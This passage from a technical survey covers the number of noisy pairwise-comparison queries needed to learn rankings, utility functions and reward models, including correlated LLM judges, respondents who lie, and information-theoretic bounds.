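Choosing which pairs to compare can still help when few comparisons are allowed, if the learner gives up the guarantee. *PARWiS* (Bhandari, 2026) tested a method that repeatedly asks about the pair whose result would change the current ranking most. Given 40 to 80 comparisons of 20 items, it found the best item in 47% of runs on simulated data and on ratings of jokes, but in only 17% on film ratings, where the top two items were nearly tied. Choosing pairs at random found the best item in at most 7% of runs.

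These results probably overstate the benefit of the active method. A blind guess among 20 items is right 5% of the time, and a learner should do better than that with 80 random comparisons, so the random baseline apparently used its answers poorly. Each figure also comes from only 30 runs, and the active method did no better with 80 comparisons than with 40.

### Rankings that the user corrects

Suppose a search engine shows a complete ranking and the user points out two neighbouring results in the wrong order. If the engine only swaps those two and shows the list again, reaching the user's preferred order can take n(n − 1)/2 corrections for n results, or 45 for ten.

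Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe do much better by applying their graph framework. Each of the n! possible rankings is a node, and an edge joins two rankings that differ by a swap of two adjacent items. Each swap changes the order of exactly one pair, so the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. Following a correct complaint therefore moves the ranking one step along a shortest path to the user's true ranking, as the framework requires.

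If all the complaints are correct, at most log₂(n!) proposals are needed, which is 21 for ten items. With noisy complaints, the average number is about

n log₂ n / I(p),

apart from smaller terms.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that an unhelpful user can force a learner to make at least order n log n proposals without lying. Each answer picks one of n − 1 neighbouring pairs and could in principle convey log₂(n − 1) bits, which might let a learner finish in order n proposals. But for about n/4 rounds, the unhelpful user complains only about pairs in which neither item has come up before. These complaints are consistent with a split of the items into a better and a worse half, and they reveal nothing about the order inside either half. The user then does the same within each half, and so on, so the number of rounds Q(n) is at least n/4 + 2Q(n/2), which gives the n log n bound.

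The framework also covers clicks. If a user skips three results and clicks the fourth, the fourth should probably come before all three. Moving it there changes the order of three pairs, so the corresponding edge has length three. But if the user may ask to swap any two items in the list, no graph has the required property.

The learner needs only a modest number of proposals, but finding each one may take a lot of computation. Ten items have 3.6 million rankings, which a computer can weigh one by one, but twenty have more than 10¹⁸. The learner doesn't have to list them all if it can draw random rankings in proportion to their weights, because a sample is enough to find a good proposal. When every complaint is correct, this means drawing a random ranking that agrees with all of them, which a known algorithm does in order n³ log n steps on average for n items.

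Noisy complaints can contradict each other, and then sampling may be intractable. If errors are extremely rare, nearly all the weight lies on the rankings that disagree with the fewest complaints, so a fast sampler would find such a ranking, which is an NP-complete problem. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample rankings according to their weights, even roughly, unless RP = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Their proof uses an error rate of 1/(2(n + 1)!) for n items, which is about one in 80 million for ten items. It doesn't rule out fast sampling at an error rate such as 0.2.

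### From a list of candidates to a utility function

A *utility function* gives every option a number, including options that the learner has never asked about. In the simplest case, each option has d features between 0 and 1, and its utility is a weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors, so a union bound over candidates seems useless.

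The standard solution is to apply the union bound to a fine grid. Suppose the learner judges each weight vector by its mean squared error, where the error is the difference between the predicted probability of an answer and the actual answer, coded as 1 or 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over T random questions is within s of its expected value for all M vectors on the grid, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

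T ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2s²).

With ten features, nine weights vary in steps of 0.01 and the tenth follows from them, so M is 101⁹. For s = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, T is about 9,400, compared with 2,400 for a list of 1,024 candidates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving any other weight vector to the nearest grid point changes the squared error by less than 0.05, so the averages for all weight vectors are within 0.15 of their expected values.

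The number of features, d, now replaces log n. A grid with spacing η has about (1/η)^(d−1) points, and the logarithm of that number is (d − 1) ln(1/η). Making the grid in the example ten times finer raises T only from 9,400 to 13,500.

The calculation also works for adaptive questions, using the range form of Azuma's inequality, because each squared error lies between 0 and 1. It then compares the score with the average of the expected errors given the history. But an accurate score doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because different weight vectors may predict the same answers to the questions asked.

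### Given pairs and chosen pairs

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) compare a learner that receives random pairs from an unknown source with one that constructs its own. The goal is either to predict which option is better in new pairs from the same source or to recover the weights of the utility function.

With random pairs and perfect answers, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η questions are enough to keep the share of wrong predictions to at most η. Ge and colleagues prove that when noise makes answers to near ties close to coin tosses, as in the Bradley–Terry model, no number of questions polynomial in 1/η is enough for every source.

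In the proof, the source always supplies the same pair, whose margin is at most e^(−1/η). For η = 0.1 the margin is about 0.000045, and majority voting at δ = 0.01 would need about a billion answers. The result is so pessimistic because it counts a wrong prediction on a near tie as a full error, even though the person hardly cares which of the two options is better. Ge and colleagues also show that a polynomial number of questions is enough when the source's pairs are spread out, which makes near ties uncommon.

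Recovering the weights can be impossible even with perfect answers. Suppose one flat in every pair is better on every feature. The person always chooses that flat, whatever the weights are, so we can't learn anything about the weights from the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, noise helps because how often the person chooses the better flat depends on the weighted difference between the two.

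A learner that chooses its pairs can run a binary search on each weight in turn. It constructs two options whose comparison cuts the remaining range of that weight roughly in half. With perfect answers, this recovers the weight vector to within distance η after on the order of d log(√d/η) questions. For ten features and η = 0.01, exact halving takes 72 questions. With noisy answers, the learner repeats each question. If the answers show no clear majority, the true weights must lie close to the current cut, so the learner stops searching in that direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of questions is polynomial in d, 1/η and log(1/δ).

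The two learners differ partly because one gets its pairs from a hostile source and the other is completely free to choose them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner that chooses nothing can still recover the weights from order (d + log(1/δ))/η² answers if it sees random pairs that vary enough in every direction. Complete freedom is rarely available, because the learner would have to write a reply, or find a flat, with exactly the features it wants.

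Choosing which pairs to compare also helps with plain rankings. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ordering K items with perfect answers takes on the order of K² log K comparisons if the pairs are random and K log K if they are chosen. To order 20 items, the learner has to compare all 19 pairs that are neighbours in the true order, because no other comparisons can determine which item in each pair ranks higher. Covering all 19 takes about 670 random comparisons on average, while merge sort never needs more than 69 comparisons to order the items.

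### Gradients from noisy comparisons

To improve a design step by step, a learner needs the *gradient* of the person's dislike f, which gives the direction in which f rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It may not need the whole utility function. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, work out how many comparisons estimating the gradient takes.

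If the error rate stays below a fixed limit under 1/2 however close the options are, the learner can find the direction to within η using order d log(1/η) comparisons, not counting repeated questions. If the error rate approaches 1/2 as the options get closer, the learner needs order d²/η⁴ comparisons, or d²/η³ if the curvature of f also changes smoothly. For d = 10 settings and η = 0.1, these formulas give about 33, 1,000,000 and 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

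The difference comes from the size of the step. The learner compares the current design with one a distance h away in a random direction and averages the results over many directions. The margin of each answer is proportional to h, so the estimate must be multiplied by d/h, which also amplifies the noise. After N answers the variance is about d²/(h²N). A large h reduces the variance, but the curvature of f then distorts the estimate by an amount proportional to h. Keeping the distortion below η requires h to be about η, and reducing the variance to η² then takes d²/η⁴ answers. If the curvature changes smoothly, the distortion is only of order h², which allows a larger step. Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can improve on the powers of d and η.

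Noisy answers to close comparisons carry information that perfect answers lack. Suppose half of a population strongly prefers a dimmer screen and the other half mildly prefers a brighter one. Perfect answers would split evenly, as they would if the strong preference were on the other side, so no number of them could show which change would raise average satisfaction. If people with weak preferences answer less consistently, the strong preference affects the totals, and "dimmer" will tend to get more than half of the answers.

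### Query bounds for reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce replies with high predicted reward. Theorems about this process usually assume a linear utility function, in which a fixed neural network supplies the features and the learner estimates only the weights.

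Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, let the learner choose both the prompts and the replies. After T comparisons, picking the replies that the learned model rates highest loses, on average, at most order

d · √(κ/T)

of reward compared with the best replies, apart from logarithms. Here κ is the largest value of 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a person prefers the first reply, over all comparisons and weights that the model allows. If the most one-sided comparison splits 98 to 2, κ is 51, and for a score gap of 10 it is about 22,000. With 1,000 features and κ = 51, bringing the loss down to 0.1 would take about five billion comparisons before constants. Earlier work had already proved a bound of the same order. The method of Li and colleagues is faster to compute, because it updates the weights after each answer without going back over old data.

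That bound is the same whether the preferences are easy or hard to learn. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, proves one that depends on the particular case. The learner has a fixed set Z of reply pairs and must predict the preferred reply in every one of them. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A known vector z of d features, with length at most 1, describes each pair.
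- For some unknown weight vector θ, a person prefers the first reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z·θ)). (The theorem also covers some other formulas.)
- Given the pairs asked about, the answers are independent, even when a pair comes up again.
- No pair is exactly tied, so the smallest value Δ of |z·θ| is above zero.
- The learner knows a lower limit κ₀ on q(1 − q) over all pairs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model predicts every pair correctly. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of answers is at most

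c(1 + ω) · Λ · (ℓρ* + ℓρ₀ + dγ/κ₀) + cℓ · r(ω).

By the union bound, both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In the formula, c is a fixed constant, ℓ is log₂(4/Δ) rounded up, and Λ is ln(2ℓ²|Z|(2 + |Z|)/δ). The quantity γ is 64(d ln 6 + ln((2 + N)/δ)), where N is the number of different pairs asked about. The terms with ω account for rounding fractional shares to whole numbers of questions.

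The most important quantity is ρ*. Suppose the learner gives each pair a certain share of the questions. The answers then determine the estimate of z·θ up to some variance, v(z) per answer, and

ρ* = the smallest possible value, over all ways to divide the questions, of the largest v(z)/(z·θ)².

The term ρ₀ is 3γ times the same expression without the division by (z·θ)².

When each pair has a feature of its own, ρ* is a sum of terms 1/(q(1 − q)(z·θ)²), the counterpart of the 1/gap² scaling in elimination. For ten such pairs, nine with a score gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, ρ* is about 450, of which the close pair contributes 400. A method that estimates all ten gaps equally precisely would need about 5,000, because it spends as much effort on each easy pair as on the hard one.

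The algorithm starts with a warm-up that gives a rough estimate of θ. It then works in rounds, and after each round it drops the pairs whose estimated gap is clearly above or below zero. At the end it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model only to the new answers. Zhao and Jun need this repetition because their confidence bound requires questions that don't depend on the answers used for the estimate. The earlier answers don't meet this requirement because they affected which pairs remained, and so which questions were asked later.

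No method that is reliable for all such problems can improve much on ρ*. If no score gap exceeds 2, the leading term of the lower limit is at least 0.84ρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)). In practice, though, terms other than the one involving ρ* may dominate the number of answers the method needs. With 1,000 pairs, ten features, κ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the warm-up alone takes about ten million answers. Asking about every pair separately and taking the majority answer for each would take about nine million, even with gaps as small as 0.1. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler method, which always asks about the pair whose confidence interval extends farthest past zero on its shorter side. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

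Both methods concentrate on comparisons whose outcome is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, agrees that one-sided comparisons reveal little about the weights, but adds that the two replies should differ strongly in their features. When two replies are nearly identical, the person's choice is nearly random and reveals little about what they value.

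People may also split evenly between two very different replies because they aren't paying attention. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the respondent's attention β multiplies the score gap. A gap of ln 4 gives an error rate of 0.2 at full attention and 0.465 at a tenth of it, so the learner may mistake a clear preference for a near tie. For small gaps, the information in an answer is proportional to β², so half the attention yields a quarter of the information. The reward model's accuracy then depends on the total information from attentive answers, not on the number of labels. If attention can be arbitrarily low, no fixed number of answers guarantees that the learner can tell even which reply people prefer. A learner that keeps returning to apparent near ties could use a large share of its questions on comparisons that people aren't reading carefully.

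## Repeated mistakes, shared bias and deliberate lies

All the bounds so far require each answer to be right with probability above 1/2, given the history. A respondent who gets only one answer in five wrong can still violate this condition.

### When a person repeats the same mistake

Suppose the favourite brightness is 300 and the person says "higher" every time the learner compares 512 with 513. The first answer had a 0.2 chance of being wrong, but once it is wrong, every repeat is wrong too, so a majority vote over 21 answers is no more accurate than a single answer. If every comparison works this way, binary search with majority voting misses the favourite 89% of the time, the same rate as without repeats.

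Different comparisons still help if their errors are independent. Instead of repeating one comparison 21 times, the learner can ask once about each of the 21 neighbouring pairs from 502 and 503 up to 522 and 523. The majority is as reliable as before unless the favourite lies in that range. This method brings the search close to the favourite, but it can't reliably identify the favourite among the last few options.

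Even asking all 1,023 comparisons doesn't reliably identify the favourite. The learner's best guess is the setting that disagrees with the fewest answers. A setting k places from the favourite fits at least as well only if at least half of the k comparisons between them are wrong, which has probability at most 0.8^k by the relative-entropy bound. Adding up this bound for every k above 30, on both sides, gives 0.0099, so the best guess is within 30 places of the favourite with probability above 0.99. But the favourite is the single best fit only about 36% of the time, and at least tied for best about 56% of the time.

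Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, prove a similar result for rankings. The learner gets one answer per pair, with independent errors, and looks for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers. That ranking is almost never exactly right for a long list. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes only the comparison between them, so if that answer is wrong, the swapped order fits the answers better. With 1,024 options and p = 0.2, this happens for about 205 of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs.

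Large mistakes are much less likely. A ranking that orders D pairs wrongly fits the answers at least as well as the true ranking only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. By Chernoff's bound, this has probability at most e^(−2ε²D). A union bound then covers all the rankings that displace the items by an average of c places. The number of these rankings is exponential in n, with an exponent that grows like log c, while the exponent in Chernoff's bound grows like c, so the union bound is tiny when c is large enough.

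Braverman and Mossel conclude that, with high probability, the average item ends up within a constant number of places of its true position, however long the list is, and no item is off by more than order log n places. Order n log n questions are enough, and the proofs also cover dependent errors if the conditional error rate stays below the cap. But the constants are large. At p = 0.2, the bound on average displacement is about 100 places, and the running time is a power of n with an exponent of order 1/ε⁴, which is 123 before constant factors.

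### Respondents who share a bias

Asking several people avoids the repeated mistakes of one person, but they may all be wrong for the same reason. Let ρ be the correlation between the response indicators of any two respondents. The share of wrong answers among m respondents then has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. The same variance would come from

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, which is called the *effective number* of answers. For 39 answers with a correlation of 0.1, it is about 8. However many people the learner asks, it never exceeds 1/ρ, or 10 in this case.

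The effective number describes the variance, so it can't simply replace m in a Chernoff bound. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.2. On one question in ten, everyone follows the same cue and gives the same answer, while on all other questions the answers are independent. The correlation between two people's answers is then 0.1, and the majority is wrong at least 2% of the time, even with a million respondents. For 39 independent answers, the additive Chernoff bound puts this risk below 0.1%. The condition on the history fails because after five wrong answers to a question, the sixth is wrong with probability 0.99.

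Language models that act as judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority verdicts of 100 human annotators, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Smarter ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge was right on 71.8% of the items. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a pairwise preference task, the effective number of independent votes was 2.0.

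*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar figure, 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges, when checking product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Even with correlated votes, the panel did better than each of its members.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

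*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. Yet on MT-Bench, a set of paired responses with expert human judgments, Qwen disagreed with the humans on 19% of the pairs that the humans hadn't called a tie, and Gemini on 17.5%. This was partly because each model favoured responses in one position. Each response appeared equally often in both positions, but the favoured position won 69% of the time for Qwen and 62.5% for Gemini. Repeating a question can reveal this bias only if the order of the responses is swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias, with its favoured position winning 50.2% of the time.

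Other measurements of consistency vary widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in 94% of cases over three runs at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Different judges agreed much less, scoring 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench but gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Asking again helps more with a judge like Qwen 3, because at least some of its errors change from run to run.

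People are inconsistent too. In the three-day retest described earlier, slight preferences changed so often that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 clear preferences for its reward model.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many inconsistent answers aren't noisy reports of a fixed preference, because people may have no opinion or may form one on the spot from the wording or the order of the options. In the data they analysed, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. This suggests that the inconsistent answers lean in one direction, and errors like that don't cancel out as the number of annotators grows. The result doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right, since removing people also changes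 whose values count.

### When people want different things

Even truthful, independent answers can give the wrong result if the goal is to find the option with the highest average utility. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person who values A more than B by x chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). If 40% of people prefer A by 0.9 and 60% prefer B by 0.4, A's average utility is higher by 0.12. But the first group chooses A 98.9% of the time and the second 11.9% of the time, so A wins only 46.7% of comparisons. Asking more people one question each would measure that percentage more precisely, but B would still be chosen more often.

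Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many questions each person has to answer. In their model, the learner draws many *contexts*, each consisting of one user and one task, and asks for d comparisons of the same two language models in each context. Utilities may differ between contexts in any way. Within a context, the answers are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a known constant β (5 in the example above). Let g be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that, for fixed β and any δ below 1/2, the smallest d that allows a correct ranking with probability 1 − δ is of order

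log(1/g),

provided that the learner can draw enough contexts.

Fewer answers can't be enough. Let q be the probability that a particular user prefers A. A sequence of d answers with w wins for A has probability q^w · (1 − q)^(d−w), which is a polynomial in q of degree d. Two populations in which q, q², …, q^d have the same averages therefore produce the same data. The utility difference is ln(q/(1 − q))/β, which isn't a polynomial, so its average can be positive in one population and negative in the other.

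The methods that achieve this order use the series

ln(q/(1 − q)) = Σ (q^k − (1 − q)^k)/k.

The probability that A wins k comparisons in a row is q^k, so d answers are enough to estimate the first d terms of the series without bias. The rest of the series shrinks exponentially with d. A more obvious method estimates each user's utilities separately, clips the estimates to the allowed range, and averages them. It needs on the order of 1/g² answers per context, because clipping creates a bias that adding more users doesn't remove.

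The number of comparisons needed depends strongly on β, which the logarithm doesn't show. For g = 0.12, the proof's bound on the missing terms requires 11 comparisons per context at β = 1 and about 360 at β = 5. In the example above, the first d terms give the right sign only when d is at least 10. One of the methods chooses the number of comparisons at random in each context and needs only a constant number on average, between 1 and 2.24 in a simulation. Real data may not provide even that many. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from the public voting site LM Arena had fewer than three votes per user, spread over different questions. Their theorem also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, so it doesn't cover people who repeat their mistakes.

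### A wrong assumed error rate

The weight updates use an assumed error rate, a, which may differ from the true rate p. The weight outside the heaviest candidate still falls by at least one bit per question, whatever a is. So a right answer gives the target an advantage of 1 + log₂(1 − a) bits, and a wrong one changes it by 1 + log₂ a bits. For a = 0.1, these are a gain of 0.85 and a loss of 2.32. The expected advantage is zero when

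p = (1 + log₂(1 − a)) / log₂((1 − a)/a).

| Assumed error rate | True error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 |

In every row, the true margin must be slightly more than half the assumed one. Below that, the proof no longer works, whatever the budget. The search may still succeed, because it always returns the candidate that disagrees with the fewest answers.

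Stopping rules are more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate. A learner that assumes an error rate of 0.1 will stop a comparison when one answer leads by four. If the assumption is correct, the verdict will be wrong less than once in 6,000 comparisons. If the true rate is 0.3, the verdict will be wrong 3.3% of the time, and a binary search with ten such comparisons will fail 28% of the time.

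Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it, because the guarantee then still holds and the learner only asks some unnecessary questions. Estimates from retests can be too low, because retests don't detect repeated mistakes.

### A limited share of lies

A respondent who lies on purpose can choose the most damaging moments, so no error rate describes the answers. A learner can still succeed if the number of lies is limited. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* gives a method for cases where the respondent can confirm or correct a proposal. For each candidate, the method counts the answers that would have to be lies if that candidate were the target, and divides the candidate's weight by a factor Γ for each such answer. It always proposes a weighted median and stops when only one candidate requires at most L lies. That candidate must be the target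 if the respondent lied at most L times.

The total weight starts at n and falls by log₂(2Γ/(Γ + 1)) bits per question on average, while the target's own weight never falls below Γ^(−L). The number of questions is therefore at most about

(log₂ n + L · log₂ Γ) / log₂(2Γ/(Γ + 1)).

If at most a known fraction r of the answers are lies, and r is below 1/2, the best choice is Γ = (1 − r)/r, and the bound becomes log₂ n / I(r). For 1,024 candidates and r = 0.2, 36 questions are enough even if up to seven of the answers are lies, wherever in the session they occur.

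If answers are wrong at random at a rate of 0.2, there is a 43% chance that more than seven of 36 are wrong. The learner should therefore plan for a larger share of wrong answers than the expected 20%. Planning for r = 1/3 gives Γ = 2, and with L = 40 the search takes at most 121 questions. At the same error rate, the expected number of wrong answers among 121 is 24.2, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of more than 40 is at most 0.0094.

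The earlier calculation for the same kind of question, also based on Hoeffding's inequality, gave a budget of 184. It used the true error rate in the updates, so each extra error lost two bits. Planning for a third of the answers to be wrong reduces the loss to one bit, which more than makes up for the smaller gain from right answers. The choice of r matters a lot. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* sets it halfway between p and 1/2, with generous constants. For p = 0.3 its formula gives 10,000 questions, although for a failure probability far below 0.01.

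With plain yes-or-no questions, the learner can tolerate fewer lies. Suppose three candidates remain, and the person may lie in a third of T answers. Any question separates at most one candidate from the other two, so the person can always give an answer that contradicts only one. Once one candidate has been contradicted T/3 times, the person lets it be ruled out and spreads the remaining contradictions over the other two. Each of those can be contradicted T/3 times without being ruled out, so after T answers the learner still can't tell which of them is the target.

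The *Framework* paper gives a strategy for comparisons on a line that works when the share of lies, r, is below 1/3. With r = 0.2 and 1,024 candidates, it needs at most 174 questions. A learner can tolerate a higher rate of random errors than of lies, because majority voting makes random errors rarer, whereas a liar can put all the lies into a few important questions.

### Lies about a ranking

Each lie adds many more queries when the learner proposes complete rankings and the person corrects them. Alon and colleagues proved the bound mentioned at the start for this setting in August 2026. It is of order n log n + nk proposals for n items and at most k lies.

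Voting cycles explain the second term. Of the three rankings abc, bca and cab, two place a before b, two place b before c, and two place c before a. Any ranking the learner proposes must go against at least one of these majorities. The person can complain about that pair, which contradicts only one of the three rankings. With n items, the person can likewise always find a complaint that contradicts only one of the n rotations of a list. Since each rotation remains possible after k contradictions, the person can keep rejecting proposals for about nk rounds.

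To match this bound, Alon and colleagues represent each ranking as a region of an n-dimensional cube. Each point in the cube gives every item a coordinate, and sorting the coordinates gives a ranking. If all complaints are true, each one cuts the remaining region with a plane. The learner proposes the ranking at the region's centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any complaint removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the region's volume. To allow for lies, the learner gradually lowers the weight of the contradicted part instead of removing it. The learner doesn't need to know k in advance.

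Fewer proposals are needed when a few features determine the ranking. If each item is a list of d known features and the person ranks items by a weighted sum of them, on the order of d² log n + dk proposals are enough. For a thousand restaurants described by five features, each lie then adds on the order of five proposals instead of a thousand.

### Preferences that change during the session

A person's favourite may also change while the learner is still asking questions. If it moves from 300 to 700 after 200 questions, the old answers still count as evidence for 300, and a method that weighs all answers equally may need about 200 new ones before its estimate switches to 700.

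Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning*, let the target move at most B times in R rounds, with at most Δ possible destinations each time. In effect, the candidates are now entire histories of the target. There are about n · Δ^B · C(R, B) of these, because the learner has to find the starting point, the destinations and the times of the moves. The expected number of rounds in which the learner proposes something other than the current target is at most

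(log₂ n + B log₂ Δ + R · H(B/R)) / I(p).

Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the leading terms for every problem of this kind.

The learner doesn't have to list the histories. After each ordinary weight update, it transfers a share B/R of each candidate's weight to the settings the target could move to. A setting that once looked impossible therefore always keeps some weight and can regain more quickly.

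Suppose the favourite brightness moves ten times in 1,000 rounds, by one step up or down each time, and p = 0.2. The bound is about 363 wrong proposals, compared with 36 for a favourite that never moves. The timing of the moves accounts for 81 of the 101 bits, and their directions for ten. With 50 moves, the bound exceeds 1,000, so it no longer guarantees even one correct proposal.

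## The usual form of a query guarantee

Theorems on learning from noisy answers tend to end in the same formula. A typical one guarantees that, with N candidates and error rate p, the learner returns the right candidate with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

(log₂ N + O(√(log N · log(1/δ))) + O(log(1/δ))) / I(p)

questions, where O(x) means at most a constant times x. Dereniowski and colleagues prove this form both for plain comparisons on a scale and for proposals on a graph.

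### What each term pays for

The proof with two crossing lines lets us put numbers on the hidden constants. Solving its budget condition for T and simplifying gives

The usual guarantee bounds the number of queries T by T ≤ (log₂ N + √(K · log₂ N · ln(1/δ)) + K · ln(1/δ)) / I(p), where K = (log₂((1 − p)/p))² / (2·I(p)).

The term log₂ N is the number of bits needed to identify one of N candidates. The bound would need no other term if the number of wrong answers always equalled its expected value.

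The middle term covers random fluctuation in the number of errors, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)T) among T answers. Since T grows roughly in proportion to log N, the standard deviation grows like √(log N). The factor √(log(1/δ)) reflects how many standard deviations the learner must allow for.

The last term comes from the required confidence, and it remains even when there is almost nothing to find out. With two candidates, log₂ N is only one bit, but at p = 0.2, a learner that stops at a fixed lead needs a lead of four to keep the risk below 0.01, which takes 6.6 answers on average.

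For p = 0.2, K is about 7.2. In the brightness example, which has 1,024 settings, the terms are 10, 18 and 33 bits, which comes to 221 questions in all. (The exact solution is 184; the simplified formula gives a higher number because it rounds up.) With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the terms are 100, 58 and 33 bits. The leading term is therefore about a sixth of the total for 1,024 settings and about half for 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

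K also varies with the error rate p, so it is not a true constant. It is 5.9 at p = 0.4, 9.5 at 0.1 and 24 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. This comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rare the errors are.

### Where 1/ε² comes from

Many papers divide by ε² instead of I(p). The two are nearly proportional, as a series that Dereniowski and colleagues use makes clear:

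I(p) = ((2ε)² + (2ε)⁴/6 + (2ε)⁶/15 + …) / (2 ln 2).

The ratio I(p)/ε² lies between 2.9 and 4 for every error rate below 1/2, so replacing one quantity with the other changes only the constant. Entropy is flat at its maximum, p = 1/2, so moving p a small distance ε away from 1/2 reduces entropy in proportion to ε² rather than ε.

The cost of a single comparison shows the same dependence. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* proves that a learner that knows p can settle a comparison with error probability δ after an average of at most

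(1/(1 − 2p)) · ⌈ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉

answers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The part in brackets is the lead at which the learner stops. For small ε this lead is about ln(1/δ)/(4ε), and each answer adds only 2ε to it on average. The learner needs a longer lead and also gets there more slowly, so 1/ε appears twice and the cost is about ln(1/δ)/(8ε²).

If a procedure has to reach a separate verdict on each of several items, and the comparison for item i has margin Δᵢ, these costs add up to something of order

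Σ log(K/δ) / Δᵢ²,

where K is now the number of verdicts. Suppose there are three comparisons, with margins of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and the total failure probability is 0.01. The formula above gives about 8, 75 and 290 answers. The closest comparison takes more than three quarters of the total, and a budget that treated all three as equally close would be 870 instead of 373. Elimination methods for finding the best few items have guarantees of this form, usually with an extra log log(1/Δᵢ) because the learner doesn't know the gaps in advance.

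### Reading a claim

A reader should first find out whether the number of questions is an average or a guaranteed maximum. Dereniowski and colleagues use "worst case" for a guaranteed maximum, although the answer may still be wrong with probability δ. Their two algorithms for plain comparisons differ only in when they stop. If every favourite is equally likely, the one with a stopping rule needs on average at most

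(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(p)

questions, or about 71 in the running example. The fixed budget, with Hoeffding's inequality, is 248. Burnashev and Zigangirov's 1974 bound has log₂((1 − p)/p) in place of the 3, which gives 67. The older bound is smaller whenever p is above 1/9. But it grows without limit as p approaches zero, even though the task is then turning into ordinary binary search.

Raising the required confidence also adds more questions to the fixed budget than to the average bound. For replies that confirm or correct a proposal, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the fixed budget from 184 to 246 questions and the average bound from 63 to 75.

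It also matters whether log(1/δ) is added to log N or multiplied by it. For a single search, multiplication suggests that the analysis can be improved, as Gretta and Price did for Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms. For other tasks, such as sorting, multiplication is unavoidable. Sorting multiplies log(1/δ) by n because about n neighbouring pairs must each be compared reliably.

The designer usually has to supply the p in the formula, and Dereniowski and colleagues list it among the inputs of the search. A cautious value of p therefore raises the query budget even when the respondent is reliable.

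The hidden constants can matter more than the other factors in the bound. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* derives constants of 4,000 for the weighting algorithm and 476,909 for the backtracking algorithm from Karp and Kleinberg's proofs. Tuning reduces them to about 31 and 2,000. With 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the proven bounds before tuning are about 6 million and 760 million questions, while plain repetition needs about 3,500.

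Lower bounds have the same problem. Ben Or and Hassidim's lower bound on the average number of questions subtracts 10 from log₂ N, so for 1,024 candidates it doesn't require a learner to ask any questions.

### A lower bound from Fano's inequality

A short proof gives a limit with no unspecified constants. Suppose the favourite J is equally likely to be any of the N candidates, and every answer is yes or no and is wrong with probability exactly p. The uncertainty about J starts at log₂ N bits, and we can bound both how much the answers remove and how much may remain.

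Given the history, the next answer has at most one bit of uncertainty. Someone who also knew J would know the right answer and be unsure only whether the person will err, an uncertainty of H(p) bits. The answer therefore reveals at most 1 − H(p) = I(p) bits about J, whatever question the learner chose, and T answers reveal at most T · I(p) bits.

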